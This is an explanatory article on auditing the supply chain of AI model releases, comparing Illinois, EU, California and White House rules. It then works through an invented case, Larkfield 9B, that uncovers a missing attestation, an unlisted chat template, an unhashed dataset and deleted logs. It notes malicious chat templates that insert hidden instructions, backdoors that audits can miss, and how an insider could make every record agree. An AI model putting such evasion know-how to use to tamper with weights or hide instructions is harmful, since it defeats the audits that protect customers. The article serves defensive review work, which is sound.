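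The reporting rule is even narrower. Unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets another of the Act's definitions. A company that found an altered weights file before it hurt anyone might not have to report it to the state.

### What the auditor may see

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. This entitlement probably covers load logs and access records for the weights. It less clearly covers a request to run the model or repeat part of its training, since the Act refers to materials.

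The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits protect trade secrets, but they can prevent the most important comparisons. An auditor who can't write down a digest can't later compare it with a public registry or a customer's copy. One solution is for the auditor to agree beforehand with the company that they may take away a list of mismatches, then bring the outside digests to the company's office and compare them there.

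### Europe, California and the White House accord

Three other sets of rules from 2025 and 2026 deal with security or auditing in different ways:

| | EU code of practice | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Must developers take part? | No, but signing helps them show compliance with the AI Act | No, neither law creates a duty to have an audit | No |
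| Security content | Protecting weights until they are public | None, since the laws regulate auditors | What models do, such as hacking other systems |
| Outside scrutiny | The EU's AI Office supervises providers | Auditors must register from 2029 | An independent auditor or evaluator |

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to protecting these models from theft and unauthorized release, and to stating which attackers, including insiders, their defences should stop. The measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering, so the code covers more of the supply chain than the Illinois Act does.

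California's AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must register with the state, and they may not evaluate systems they helped to build. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires the report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, a rule Illinois lacks. A voluntary review of a model's supply chain for a customer would usually fall outside the law, because the company doesn't need the reviewed controls to comply with a statute.

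SB 813 requires the state to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. This limit is sensible because a competent audit can still miss a backdoor.

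President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

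The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The controls it quotes concern a model's capabilities and behaviour, with no mention of the security of weights, training data or build systems. A company could therefore satisfy the accord without showing an auditor any release manifests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable. The accord also seems too weak to replace the Illinois audit as a federal equivalent, because it doesn't require anything.

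### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the main international standard for audits of matters other than financial accounts, defines two levels of confidence that an auditor can offer, called reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the controls were effective in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the controls were ineffective.

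American accountants call reasonable-assurance work an examination and limited-assurance work a review. Ernst & Young's report on Apple's servers was an examination. Even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, since auditors test samples and people can forge documents.

The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards" without naming a level, so a reader who sees "substantially complied" should check which level the auditor worked to. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a related objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist and large accounting firms could already do the work.

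Didech's reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because auditing standards cover how to gather evidence but not how well a company has to protect its weights. Until somebody sets that benchmark, auditors can mostly check companies only against their own promises. That is still worth doing, because an auditor can establish whether a company broke a promise.

### The design of a control and its operation

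An auditor can ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether they did follow it over a period. In accounting, a Type 1 report covers a control's design at one date. A Type 2 report also covers how the control operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose a company requires two people to approve every release. A reviewer can assess the rule's design by reading it and checking whether the platform's settings let an administrator bypass it. To assess its operation, the reviewer needs the approval records for actual releases. If 5 percent of a large number of releases lacked an approval, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If there were only 14 releases, checking them all would be simpler.

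Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. The Act's wording supports this, because companies must implement and comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. But the Act doesn't specify how much of the year the auditor has to test, and an auditor who looked only at the settings on one day in December would learn little about a release in March.

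### A fictional release: Larkfield 9B

The company, model and records in this example are invented. Larkfield trains a model that answers gardening questions, publishes its weights in an outside registry and hosts it for customers. A library service wants to offer the hosted version to its readers and hires a reviewer, who starts work on 30 November 2026 with read-only access to Larkfield's records. Larkfield is far too small for the Illinois Act to apply.

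The reviewer begins with the files running on Larkfield's servers and works backwards. Short codes stand for digests:

| Record | Who writes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Load log, 28 November | Larkfield | Weights e57, tokenizer 1d0, configuration 44c, chat template 9b3 |
| Release manifest | Larkfield, with a signature | Weights e57, tokenizer 1d0, configuration 44c |
| Registry entry, 3 August | The registry | Release 14, with the same three files |
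| Attestation | GitHub's build system | Weights e57, workflow release.yml, main branch, run 812 |
| Training record | Larkfield | Output e57, inputs 4f8, c21 and a web address |
| Data inventory | Larkfield | plant-guides (4f8), forum-posts (c21), seed-lists (the same web address) |

The reviewer downloads release 14, hashes the weights and gets e57. The manifest's signature is valid and comes from the signer named in the library's contract. The attestation names the expected repository, workflow and branch. The reviewer also checks the workflow file for the warning signs that preceded the TanStack attack and finds none.

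The digest e57 appears in every record from the load log to the training record, so the trail for the weights is unbroken, but some parts of it are weaker than others. GitHub's attestation doesn't cover the training because the workflow only packages finished weights. The link between the weights and the data depends on two records that Larkfield wrote itself.

Larkfield's security statement makes four claims, and the reviewer finds a defect in the evidence for each.

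#### Fourteen releases and thirteen attestations

Larkfield claims that its workflow built and attested every release. The registry lists 14 releases since January, but GitHub has only 13 attestations. These counts don't show which releases lack attestations, or how many. If the workflow had run twice for one release, for example, the 13 attestations might cover only 12 releases. The reviewer checks each release's digest against the attestations and finds that release 9, from 12 May, has none.

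An employee may have uploaded release 9 by hand because the build service was down that day. Or someone with a stolen registry token may have uploaded altered files, as the Ultralytics attacker did when publishing packages without attestations in the second wave. The reviewer should ask the registry which account uploaded the files and how, and ask GitHub for its list of runs on 12 May. Comparing the weights in release 9 with the output of Larkfield's training run would also help. The load logs can show whether customers received that release.

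#### A chat template missing from the manifest

Larkfield claims to serve customers exactly what it signed. All three files in the manifest are on the servers, but the load log also lists a fourth file, the chat template 9b3, which is not in the manifest. A reviewer who checked only that the manifest's files were on the servers would miss it.

Someone on the operations team may have added the template to fix a formatting problem, or an attacker could have added it to insert hidden instructions like those in the malicious templates on Hugging Face. The reviewer should ask for the template's text, which is usually short enough to read in full, and for the deployment record showing who added it and when. Larkfield should also state whether its safety tests used the same template.

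#### A dataset without a digest

Larkfield claims that its inventory identifies all the data used in training. For seed-lists, the inventory gives a web address but no digest, and the training record also lacks a digest. The reviewer finds this by checking whether every dataset in the inventory has a digest that also appears among the training run's inputs.

The team may have copied the address from the dataset's web page without thinking to hash the download. But the contents could have changed before Larkfield fetched them, for instance if an attacker had bought an expired domain, or an employee could have replaced them afterwards. The reviewer should ask whether Larkfield kept the downloaded copy and any log of the download's date and size. It would also be useful to compare a digest that another user of the dataset recorded at about the same time. Hashing today's contents would not help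 on its own, since nothing connects them to the version Larkfield used. A summary of the kind the EU requires would not help either, because it has no digests.

#### Build logs deleted after 90 days

Larkfield claims that its release controls worked all year. To test this, the reviewer asks for the log of run 812, which would show what the workflow downloaded and whether it restored anything from a cache. The run took place on 3 August, and GitHub deleted its log on 1 November under Larkfield's 90-day retention setting. The logs of the earlier releases were already gone.

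The harmless explanation is likely, because GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default. An insider who knew this could still have made an altered build early enough for its log to be deleted before the review. The reviewer should ask for the platform's record of changes to the retention setting, since a recent reduction would be suspicious. Larkfield's security monitoring system may also have copies of the logs.

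Companies under the Illinois Act could have the same problem. They must keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the Act has no similar rule for the logs behind the report. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and is audited once a year, the auditor would have evidence for about a quarter of the year. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation for their results for at least ten years, but that can't recover logs the company deleted before the audit.

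### Wording the findings

Each finding should name the claim it tests and the records it relies on. "Supported" means that the records agree with the claim. "Contradicted" means that at least one record conflicts with it, which may be the result of a mistake instead of an attack. "Not determinable" means that the records needed to decide are missing or unreliable. For Larkfield, the reviewer might write:

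| Claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| The workflow built and attested every release | Contradicted: release 9 has no attestation. Where its files came from is not determinable. |
| Customers receive exactly the signed files | Supported for the weights, tokenizer and configuration on 28 November, by Larkfield's own load log. Contradicted for the chat template. |
| The inventory identifies all the training data | Not determinable for seed-lists, because no record fixes its contents. Supported for the other two datasets, by Larkfield's own training record. |
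| Release controls worked all year | Contradicted for release 9, which lacks an attestation. Not determinable for the other 13, because their build logs no longer exist. |

The words "secure" and "verified" don't appear in the table, because no record examined could justify them. The table also separates a broken rule from the harm it may have caused. If the registry confirms that a Larkfield engineer uploaded release 9, and its weights match the training run's output, the reviewer can say that the records support an innocent origin for the release, but the claim that every release had an attestation would still be false.

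A claim marked "not determinable" has not passed, so the library has to decide whether it can accept the uncertainty. It might accept the missing digest for a small public dataset, but refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the template.

### Why several lists are better than one

Auditors test whether a list's entries are real by looking for evidence of each one, and whether the list is complete by starting from separate evidence and looking for each item on the list. A reviewer who read only Larkfield's 13 attestations would have found 13 valid signatures and nothing wrong. Finding the missing attestation required comparing them with the registry's list.

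The auditor should also look for attestations with no matching release, which might come from a build that failed its tests or from a release that somebody quietly deleted. Customers' download records and the cloud provider's bills can provide further lists to compare.

The benefit depends on whether different people or systems compile the lists. Suppose each of two lists misses 5 percent of releases:

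```
omissions are independent:       0.05 x 0.05  = 0.0025, or 1 release in 400 missing from both
one program writes both lists:                  0.05,   or 1 release in 20 missing from both
```

In the second case, the lists always agree, and a reviewer may take this as strong evidence of completeness. Before relying on a match, the reviewer should find out where each list gets its entries and who can edit it. Larkfield's comparison was useful because separate companies run the registry and GitHub, and Larkfield's staff could not quietly change both records.

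### An insider who controls every list

Suppose Larkfield ran its own registry, attestation store and log, and one administrator could edit all three. The administrator could delete every trace of release 9, and the reviewer would find 13 releases and 13 attestations. The jump from release 8 to release 10 could suggest a deletion, unless the administrator renumbered the later releases.

Records that other people hold are much harder to alter or delete. A customer who had installed release 9 might still have its manifest, and the administrator could not have quietly removed an entry from an independently run transparency log.

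A careful insider would avoid creating outside records. They could alter a copy of the weights on their own computer, put it on one server and serve it to a single customer under the usual name. If they had also changed the program that writes the load log, the log would show e57 for that server too. Every list would then agree, including those kept by the registry and GitHub, because neither company would have received the altered file. The reviewer would need evidence that the insider couldn't write, such as a hardware attestation from that server that includes a digest of the weights it loaded.
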